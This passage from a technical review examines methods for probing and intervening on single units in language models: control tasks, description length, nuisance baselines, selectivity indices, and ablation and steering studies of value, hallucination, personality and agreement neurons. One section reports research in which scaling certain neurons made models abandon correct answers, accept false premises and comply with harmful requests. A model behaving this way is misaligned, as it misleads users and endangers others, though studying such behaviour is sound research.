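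In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) respond to Pimentel and colleagues by counting only the information that a chosen family of probes can extract, rather than taking mutual information as the goal. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can't extract it. A unit score fits this definition well because it measures what a straight line can extract from one coordinate.

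### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to predict the labels as well as the final probe's accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In their "online code", she sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, using log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels. If the probe gives the correct next label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂p bits. They retrain after each new block of labels, which is about as large as all the earlier blocks combined. The total number of bits is the description length, and it is high for a probe that needs many examples, even if the probe eventually becomes accurate.

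Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with two-hidden-layer probes. With word embeddings as input, the probe was more accurate on the control tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the control tags (302 kilobits). Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the control tags in eight, while description length was always shorter for the real ones. A second method of calculating description length, which counts the probe's weights directly, gave the same result. Researchers still use description-length probes, as in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

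A one-unit probe learns its two parameters from few examples, so description length ranks units much as held-out loss does. But the same idea can put a price on the search. Alice must also tell Bob which of the 4,096 units to use, which takes 12 bits. Naming a set of eight takes about 81 bits. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the best uninformative unit in the example with 500 texts saves

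−(500/2) · log₂(1 − 0.029) ≈ 10.6 bits

so it doesn't even repay the cost of naming it. A unit with an R² of 0.1 would save 38 bits.

### Correlates that random labels miss

Random labels break every link between the text and the property, including links through word frequency, text length or position. If older texts in a dataset are longer, a unit that tracks length will predict real dates but not random ones, so its selectivity will be high. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

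Some controls randomise the labels but preserve a suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful cue. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another.

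Jiang similarly moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another, so every label kept its position. On the bracket-nesting task, control probes reached about 24% accuracy, which is what position alone allows, and real probes reached 100%. If this baseline also applies to the deletion experiment, position could account for some of the 31% to 45% accuracy that remained after Jiang deleted 100 directions.

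A nuisance baseline is a regression that uses only the suspected correlates. The researcher then adds the unit and calculates the partial R², the share of the remaining variance that the unit explains:

partial R² = (R² of nuisances and unit − R² of nuisances) / (1 − R² of nuisances)

Suppose text length alone predicts the year with an R² of 0.49, and two units both rise with the year:

| | Correlation with length | Unit score | Unit score minus 0.49 | R² of length and unit | Partial R² |
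|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.494 | 0.009 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.16 | −0.33 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

Unit A has the higher score but adds almost nothing to the length baseline, while unit B adds a lot. Subtracting the baseline's score from each unit's score still ranks A first and makes both units look useless. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues made the same argument about whole layers. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. When they also gave the probe the word embeddings, they found that the information the layers added to those embeddings lasted much deeper into the model.

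Garg compares a probe's gain over the baseline with the "headroom", the gap between the baseline and the best prediction possible from the full input. For some published results, the baseline leaves little headroom. Probes identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier using only short word and character sequences from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. By contrast, truth probes trained on number comparisons reached 97% on statements about Spanish–English translations, where the text-only baseline scored 49%.

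A text baseline can have thousands of predictors, so a single unit may score far below it and still add information that the baseline lacks. Partial R² is a fairer test, though it can only adjust for correlates that the researcher has measured. If length is nonlinearly related to the year and the baseline is linear, a unit that tracks length can still have a positive partial R² because it captures part of the relationship that the baseline misses.

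Carefully chosen negative examples control for features that correlate with the one being tested. To test a unit for past tense, a researcher can pair each past-tense sentence with a present-tense version that has the same length and verb position. The dataset also needs rare lookalikes and ordinary text, as the title neuron and the "social security" neurons showed.

### Untrained models

Running the same probes on a model with random weights shows how much of a score comes from the input and the architecture. The result depends heavily on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and a linear probe still reached 96.3% on parts of speech, compared with 97.2% for the trained first layer. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, including the embeddings, and their linear probe's accuracy fell from 90% to 39%. The two studies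 used different models and probes, but the embeddings probably account for much of the gap between 96.3% and 39%, since most words usually have the same part of speech wherever they appear.

Single units can also score above chance without training. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) simulates 14 networks of neurons with random connections. Depending on the network, between 14% and 82% of the neurons had an AUC significantly different from 0.5 for the choice being decoded. The average difference was only 0.04, but it was also small in recordings from real neurons, at 0.05 to 0.08. A significant unit score is therefore weak evidence that training created the unit's response. When a search selects the best unit in a trained model, the relevant baseline is the best unit that the same search finds in the untrained model.

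### When a unit is selective

Researchers also call individual units selective if they respond more strongly to one class than to others. This unit selectivity is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) introduced a widely used measure, the class selectivity index:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean for all other classes. If activations can't be negative, the index runs from 0 for equal means to 1 for a unit that responds to only one class.

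In current language models, residual-stream units and many MLP activations can be negative, and the index then stops making sense. Means of 1 and −0.9 give 19, means of −1 and −3 give −0.5, and means of 1 and −1 require dividing by zero. *Feature contamination* (2024) avoids this by using absolute values in the denominator and comparing the top class with the average over all classes. But any unit with a positive top mean and a negative average then scores almost exactly 1, even if the two values are 0.001 and −0.001.

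A unit with a high index can also predict poorly when no activation is negative. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on 2% of French texts and 0.1% of other texts, and 0 on the rest. Its means are 0.2 and 0.01, so its index is 0.90. But it misses 98% of French texts, and its AUC is 0.51. Another unit might have means of 11 and 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its index is 0.05, but it separates the classes perfectly. The index compares means without accounting for how much the activations vary around them.

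Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found this problem in the image classifier AlexNet. The units with the highest selectivity missed many images of their preferred object, responded to many other images, or both. They recommend measures based on hits and false alarms, which AUC and F1 also use.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

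Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether image classifiers need selective units. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised the average class selectivity index. In one network, lowering the average from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network, in one case to about 25%.

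Penalizing selectivity in single units could have shifted it to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combinations in each layer. These also became less selective overall, although they hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. The experiments show that a network can classify images well with few class-selective units, but its units may still be individually informative, because a unit with some information about many classes has a low selectivity index.

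*Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposes that larger language models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one feature, and describes a method for suppressing these neurons during training. Part of its motivation is that removing a neuron that responds to French has a smaller effect in a larger model. This is weak support for the proposal because redundancy could also explain the smaller effect.

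*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that one-layer networks could become more monosemantic without losing performance if few features were active at once. Text plausibly meets this condition better than the images in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, where the preferred "feature" was a whole object class. How much selective units hurt performance may therefore depend on the data and on what counts as a feature. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) revisits the question for language models.

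## Whether the model uses the units that score well

To show that a model uses a unit to choose between masculine and feminine words, a researcher needs three kinds of evidence. A held-out score can show that the unit predicts grammatical gender. To show that the model's output depends on the unit, the researcher has to change the unit's activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes. To show that the output depends on the unit for gender in particular, the researcher has to find a change that affects gender but leaves most other things, such as the model's choice of noun, unchanged.

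A unit can predict gender perfectly even if no later layer uses it. Changing a unit can ruin the output for reasons unrelated to gender, as can happen with the outlier coordinates of the residual stream. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the first point about whole layers. It also describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the direction a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed. Other studies run the same kind of test on individual units.

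### Zeroing, averaging and shifting

Suppose a residual-stream unit's activation averages 9 on masculine words and 11 on feminine words. A later layer subtracts 10 from the activation and treats a negative result as masculine and a positive one as feminine.

The simplest intervention is to set the unit to zero. In this example, the later layer would then compute −10, whereas a typical masculine word gives −1. Instead of erasing the information about gender, the researcher has inserted a masculine signal ten times stronger than normal. Zeroing would erase the signal if the averages were −1 and 1 and the later layer subtracted nothing. Zeroing is therefore fairly safe for MLP activations that are near zero on most tokens, but risky for units whose activations are usually far from zero.

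Setting the unit to its mean of 10 removes its information about gender without creating an extreme value. Arora and colleagues tested their agreement circuits this way. But a mean can also be unnatural. A unit that is always 0 or 20 never has an activation of 10. Even if a unit does sometimes have an activation of 10, that value may never occur together with the current activations of the other units.

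Zeroing units and setting them to their means can both miss units that the model uses. If a later layer uses the average of 100 copies of a signal, setting the ten best copies to their means removes only a tenth of the signal, and the output may not change. Later layers may also compensate for the missing part, an effect called self-repair. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) gives self-repair as a reason to steer in both directions instead, strengthening a concept where it is weak and weakening it where it is strong. It also steers an irrelevant factor, the day of the week, as a placebo that should have almost no effect.

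Shifting adds the difference between the class averages, so the unit's value for a masculine word might move from 9 to 11. This tests a more precise prediction, that the output will become feminine and not just worse. However, researchers often use steps several times larger than the natural difference. A large enough step can change the output through a unit whose normal variation has no effect, so a successful shift shows that the model can respond to the unit, but not that it normally relies on it.

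All these methods need a comparison with other units. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses a typical control, suppressing the same number of randomly selected neurons in five separate trials. The model still produced output in the required format 100% of the time with the neurons under study suppressed, 99% with them amplified, and 97% with random neurons suppressed, so broken formatting could not explain the results. Random units are a weak control if the units under study have much larger activations, because zeroing larger activations changes the layer more.

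### Changing gender, number and tense in BERT

Antverg and Belinkov were among the first to test whether the model uses the units that are best for probing. They changed residual-stream units at a word's position in layer 2, 7 or 12 of multilingual BERT and let the remaining layers predict the word. They had not masked the word, so a different prediction usually meant the intervention had worked in some way.

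They counted an error as intended if the model produced another form of the same word with a different value of the property. When they intervened on tense, for example, changing "makes" to "made" counted, but changing it to "prepared" did not. Counting these errors tests whether the model uses the units to determine that property, whereas the total error rate shows only that the output depends on the units in some way.

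Zeroing about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, didn't affect the output in most cases. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or "if", and after 600 to 700 units were zeroed, it produced meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked units worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

To shift a word from one class to another, they changed each selected unit by

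xⱼ → xⱼ + αⱼ · (mean of the target class − mean of the current class)

The multiplier αⱼ was 8 for the top-ranked unit and fell to 0 for the lowest. In tests of maximum values from 1 to 12, small values caused few intended errors, while large ones caused more errors, both intended and unintended. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 units in the Probeless ranking, which is based on differences in means, produced intended errors on 37% of words and errors of any kind on 49%. Zeroing the same 50 units produced no intended errors and changed only 1% of the predictions.

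The table compares the three rankings at the point where changing more units stopped producing many more intended errors. Each cell gives the share of intended errors and the number of units changed, averaged over the three layers.

| Property | Linear weights | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 42%, 57 units | 34%, 113 units | 39%, 30 units |
| Spanish number | 26%, 103 units | 18%, 93 units | 33%, 57 units |
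| Spanish gender | 28%, 77 units | 24%, 80 units | 35%, 47 units |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for probing with small sets of units but the worst for changing the model's output. Probeless usually did worse than the other two rankings at probing, but it generally needed the fewest units to change the output. It also caused more unintended errors, so many of the units it selects affect other properties.

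Part of Probeless's advantage comes from the test itself, because the intervention shifts each unit by a multiple of the same difference in means that Probeless uses to rank units. For a given number of units, Probeless therefore tends to change the layer more than the other rankings do. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total shift. This difference in shift size doesn't explain the contrast between zeroing and shifting, because both used the same units. The result also varies by model. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless.

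### Value neurons

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports a much larger effect from zeroing a small set of units. Xu and colleagues looked for units that predict whether a model will eventually solve a problem. They call these value neurons, after neurons in the brain that represent the value of a choice, but the units are residual-stream coordinates.

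They selected these units jointly. They trained a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on the whole residual stream, to make its estimates consistent from one token to the next and its last estimate match whether the answer was correct. They then ranked the residual-stream units by the total size of the weights connecting each to the hidden layer, and removed the lowest-ranked units from the probe's input. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of the units as with all of them.

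This result could also reflect redundancy, and large weights don't guarantee high unit scores. The predictions were only modestly accurate because they were made at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Across four models and two benchmarks, the average AUC was 0.67 for value neurons, 0.60 for a linear probe on the full layer, and 0.62 for question length alone. In the smallest model, question length had a higher AUC than the value neurons on both benchmarks.

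Xu and colleagues intervened on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason about mathematics. They zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For comparison, they zeroed a random 1% and three other selections of the same size. The first was chosen by a probe trained in the same way, but to predict the next token instead of success. The second was chosen by the size of the weights in the feed-forward block, and the third by Wanda, a pruning method that combines the sizes of weights and activations. With no neurons zeroed, the model's accuracy was 75.2%.

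| Units set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| From next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| Wanda | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

This is strong evidence that the model's output depends on the units, but much weaker evidence that the model uses them to estimate its chance of success. Zeroing any unit that the model needs to write coherent mathematics would also lower accuracy.

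To test specificity, Xu and colleagues zeroed the layer-2 value neurons on other tasks. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, which contains science questions. On two tests of factual recall, it rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. Zeroing the units therefore hurt reasoning more than recall, but general damage could produce a similar pattern, because the reasoning tasks may require longer answers. If the intervention caused a fatal mistake on 0.2% of tokens, a five-token answer would avoid one 99% of the time, but a 300-token solution would do so only 55% of the time. A more direct test would shift the units towards their usual activations on easy problems and check whether the model becomes more confident.

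Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary. They warn that the selected units may overlap with coordinates that have large activations, and that a probe trained on different sampled answers might select different units. In layer 2, they compared the value neurons with several kinds of outlier. Zeroing the value neurons lowered accuracy on MATH500 to 37.0%. Accuracy was 76.0% after zeroing coordinates with massive activations, and 65.8% after zeroing "rogue dimensions", which dominate measures of similarity between activation vectors. These outliers alone therefore don't seem to explain the effect in that layer. The comparison doesn't cover layer 5, where zeroing value neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, and Xu and colleagues leave a fuller study of the overlap to future work.

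### Hallucination neurons

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons that predict when a model will hallucinate. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. This filter removes cases where a wrong answer was just an unlucky sample.

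For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream by the length of the whole MLP block's output. They averaged this ratio over the tokens that state the answer and, separately, over all the other tokens. They then trained a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else. They defined hallucination neurons as those with positive weights, so whether a neuron was selected depended on the other neurons in the regression. In six models, these made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all MLP neurons.

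The selected neurons predicted hallucinations better than an equal number of random neurons in nearly every test. On new trivia answers in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, for example, their accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 61.7% for random neurons. They also predicted hallucinations on biomedical questions and, except in Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about things that don't exist. In that model, their accuracy on questions about nonexistent things was 43.1%, lower than the 50.6% for random neurons.

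Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the hallucination neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when challenged, or complied with a harmful request. These behaviours generally became more common as the factor increased, though not steadily in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

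Two features of the design weaken this conclusion. The paper describes a random-neuron control for prediction but not for the scaling experiment, so tripling the activations of other neurons might have similar effects. The strength of the lasso penalty also depended partly on how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. The neurons are therefore not simply the best predictors of hallucination, and good trivia performance after suppression is partly a result of how they were selected.

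Later studies measured factual errors directly. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, selected neurons with the same kind of joint probe in five models and six domains, including law, finance and computer code. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 when they applied a probe from one domain to another. Some of the drop may come from counting very different kinds of mistake as hallucination, since the finance task was to judge the sentiment of a sentence and the code task was to detect security flaws.

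Vaddi and Vaddi then scaled the neurons in three of the models, again with factors from 0 to 3. Setting the neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate within a domain by only 0.2 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by less than 0.1. Scaling random neurons also had almost no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but that scaling them is not sufficient to control it.

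*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports that zeroing selected neurons slightly lowered accuracy. In Gemma 3 4B, zeroing nine jointly selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In a medical version of the model, zeroing seven selected neurons lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while zeroing random ones raised it to 50.4%. The researchers interpret these results as support for a causal role, but their significance test compares zeroing the selected neurons with no intervention, not with zeroing random ones. In the medical model, zeroing random neurons changed accuracy more than zeroing the selected ones did. The drop in accuracy is also odd, since suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should make a model more accurate.

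The same researchers found that the selection of neurons was unstable. When they repeated it on resampled data, two sets shared on average 45% to 69% of their combined neurons, depending on the dataset. When they replaced the lasso penalty with a ridge penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked neurons.

### A readable signal in medical models

The medical study, *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, July 2026), scored MLP neurons both singly and jointly in three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 21,000 questions per model from four datasets. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They ranked the neurons in a layer by individual AUC, counting neurons whose activation falls for hallucinations as well as those whose activation rises. They also fitted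 joint probes to the top neurons, to random neurons and to the whole layer.

The top-ranked neurons did better than random ones only in small sets, mainly below about 50 neurons, and the difference had disappeared by about 300. A lasso probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, far more than Gao and colleagues' probes did. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the signal is distributed and redundant. The single direction along which activations vary most had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.79 on its own.

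But this signal may have less to do with hallucination than it seems, because the datasets differ greatly in difficulty. PMC-LLaMA, for example, hallucinated on 75% of the questions in one dataset and 7% in another. A probe can therefore do well on the combined data by detecting which dataset a question comes from. The last column of the table gives the AUC, calculated from the published counts, of a predictor that uses only each dataset's hallucination rate.

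| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Meditron | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

For PMC-LLaMA, the probe predicts errors barely better than knowing which dataset an example came from. Probes trained within its two largest datasets had an AUC of only about 0.55. Almost any few hundred neurons probably reflect the differences in format and subject between datasets, which would explain why random subsets do so well. Llama 3.1's activations do predict errors within individual datasets, where its probes had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.95. But the comparison with random neurons used the combined data, so it doesn't establish that the signal within a dataset is equally redundant.

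The researchers steered the neurons with the highest contribution scores in the layer where detection worked best. They also steered along the direction of greatest variation and along the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and correct answers. The controls were random neurons, unrelated directions and steering at zero strength. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not reliably change the share of correct answers, and steering had no significant advantage over the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

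Vankadaru and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tests had little chance of detecting an effect, in several cases because the held-out data contained fewer than 50 hallucinations. They also limit their conclusion to steering at a single layer. If the signal is redundant across layers as well as neurons, changing one layer could have no effect even though the model uses the information.

### Where the hallucination studies differ

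Gao and colleagues describe a very small set of predictive neurons, while Vankadaru and colleagues describe a signal in hundreds. These findings are compatible because a few neurons can be enough for prediction even when many others carry the same information. Gao and colleagues' percentages correspond to about nine neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and 35 in Gemma 3 4B. With sets this small, the medical study also found that selected neurons do better than random ones.

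The number of neurons that a lasso probe keeps depends on the penalty and the amount of data as well as the model. Gao and colleagues had 2,000 answers and tuned the penalty partly to preserve the model's abilities, while the medical study had ten times as many questions. Gao and colleagues also read the activations from the answer itself, but the medical study read them before the answer, when the model may not yet have selected a false statement.

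The interventions differ even more:

| Study | Intervention | Outcome | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Scaling across layers | Over-compliance | Generally rose with scaling | Not described |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Scaling across layers | Hallucination rate | Changed by less than 1 point | Almost no change |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Gemma 3 4B | Zeroing across layers | Trivia accuracy | Fell by 2.4 points | Fell by 1.4 points |
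| Vankadaru and colleagues | Steering in one layer | Correct medical answers | Changed by 0.012 | Changed by 0.008 |

None of the three later studies tested over-compliance, so they don't refute Gao and colleagues' causal claim. However, they make it unlikely that scaling these neurons would effectively reduce factual errors. To settle whether the neurons control compliance, researchers would need to repeat the original experiment with random neurons whose contributions to the residual stream are equally large.

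### Personality concepts

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) compared how an intervention affected a probe with how it affected the model's own answers. They asked models which of five personality traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, was described by each of the 60 statements in a personality questionnaire. The experiment therefore concerns how a model recognises personality concepts, not whether it has a personality.

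Each MLP unit was scored separately, using its value just before the nonlinearity at the last token. The score was average precision, which is high if statements about one trait produce the unit's highest values. With an average of 12 statements per trait and thousands of units per layer, many units will score well by chance. The intervention was also very broad, setting the top 30% of units for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their values on statements about that trait. Some runs also set the units for the correct trait to the 1st percentile of their values on other statements.

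In Llama 3 8B, changing the units in layer 16 made a linear probe on the residual stream output the target trait in over 80% of cases for some traits. This is weak evidence that the model uses the units, because a layer's MLP activations feed directly into its residual stream. Pushing thousands of them towards their values for one trait should therefore shift the probe's output towards that trait.

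The model's own answers are a better test, and they changed less. Even when Harada and Hamada altered the top 30% of units across all layers, the model named the target trait in at most about half of cases. Its answer often changed to extraversion when the target was another trait. When they altered only the units in layer 16, the success rate was close to zero, although a similar intervention had controlled the probe. They describe no control with random units, so it is unclear how much of the effect on the answers depends on selecting units by score. Changing 30% of a model's MLP units also can't show that a concept is localised in a few of them.

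### Units shared across types of agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, provide better-controlled evidence from units scored one at a time. They used 67 grammatical phenomena in English, each with 1,000 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. For each phenomenon, they used a t-test to compare every residual-stream unit's absolute activation at the last token between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They selected the top 1% of units across all layers in each of seven models.

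The selection was stable. When they selected units separately from each half of the sentences, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, whereas random sets would share 1%. As a control, they relabelled half of the grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, and the overlap fell to 1.03%. It should have stayed high if the method had simply picked outlier coordinates or responded to the sentence templates.

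The researchers selected units on half of the pairs and tested the intervention on the other half, counting a model as correct when it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a random 1% of units. Selected units also had a larger effect than random ones when set to their means, so the result doesn't depend on zero being an unnatural value. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral to only 0.8 in DeepSeek. Phenomena with more stable sets of units did not show larger effects, so a stable ranking can't replace an intervention as evidence that the model uses the units.

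Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared the units for different phenomena. The sets of units overlapped for three types of agreement: between subjects and verbs ("the dogs bark"), determiners and nouns ("these dogs"), and pronouns and the words they refer to ("the girl saw herself"). Depending on the type, a set shared an average of 15% to 23% of its units with the sets for the other types of agreement, but only 6% to 8% with sets for unrelated phenomena. Phenomena in other traditional categories, such as quantifiers and irregular forms, hardly grouped together.

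Some of this overlap may not be specific to grammar. Thirteen percent of the agreement units also responded when nouns or verbs were replaced with other words that kept the sentences grammatical. This is well above chance and close to the lowest overlap between types of agreement.

The overlap also extended across languages in Gemma. Agreement units for Russian overlapped with those for English by about 10%, and those for Chinese by about 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

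Kryvosheieva and colleagues point out that the evidence for shared units is still mostly correlational. Their intervention shows that the models' judgements about a phenomenon depend on the units selected for it, but it doesn't test whether units shared by two phenomena have the same function in both. If subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement rely on a common mechanism, zeroing only the units they share should impair both much more than it impairs unrelated phenomena.
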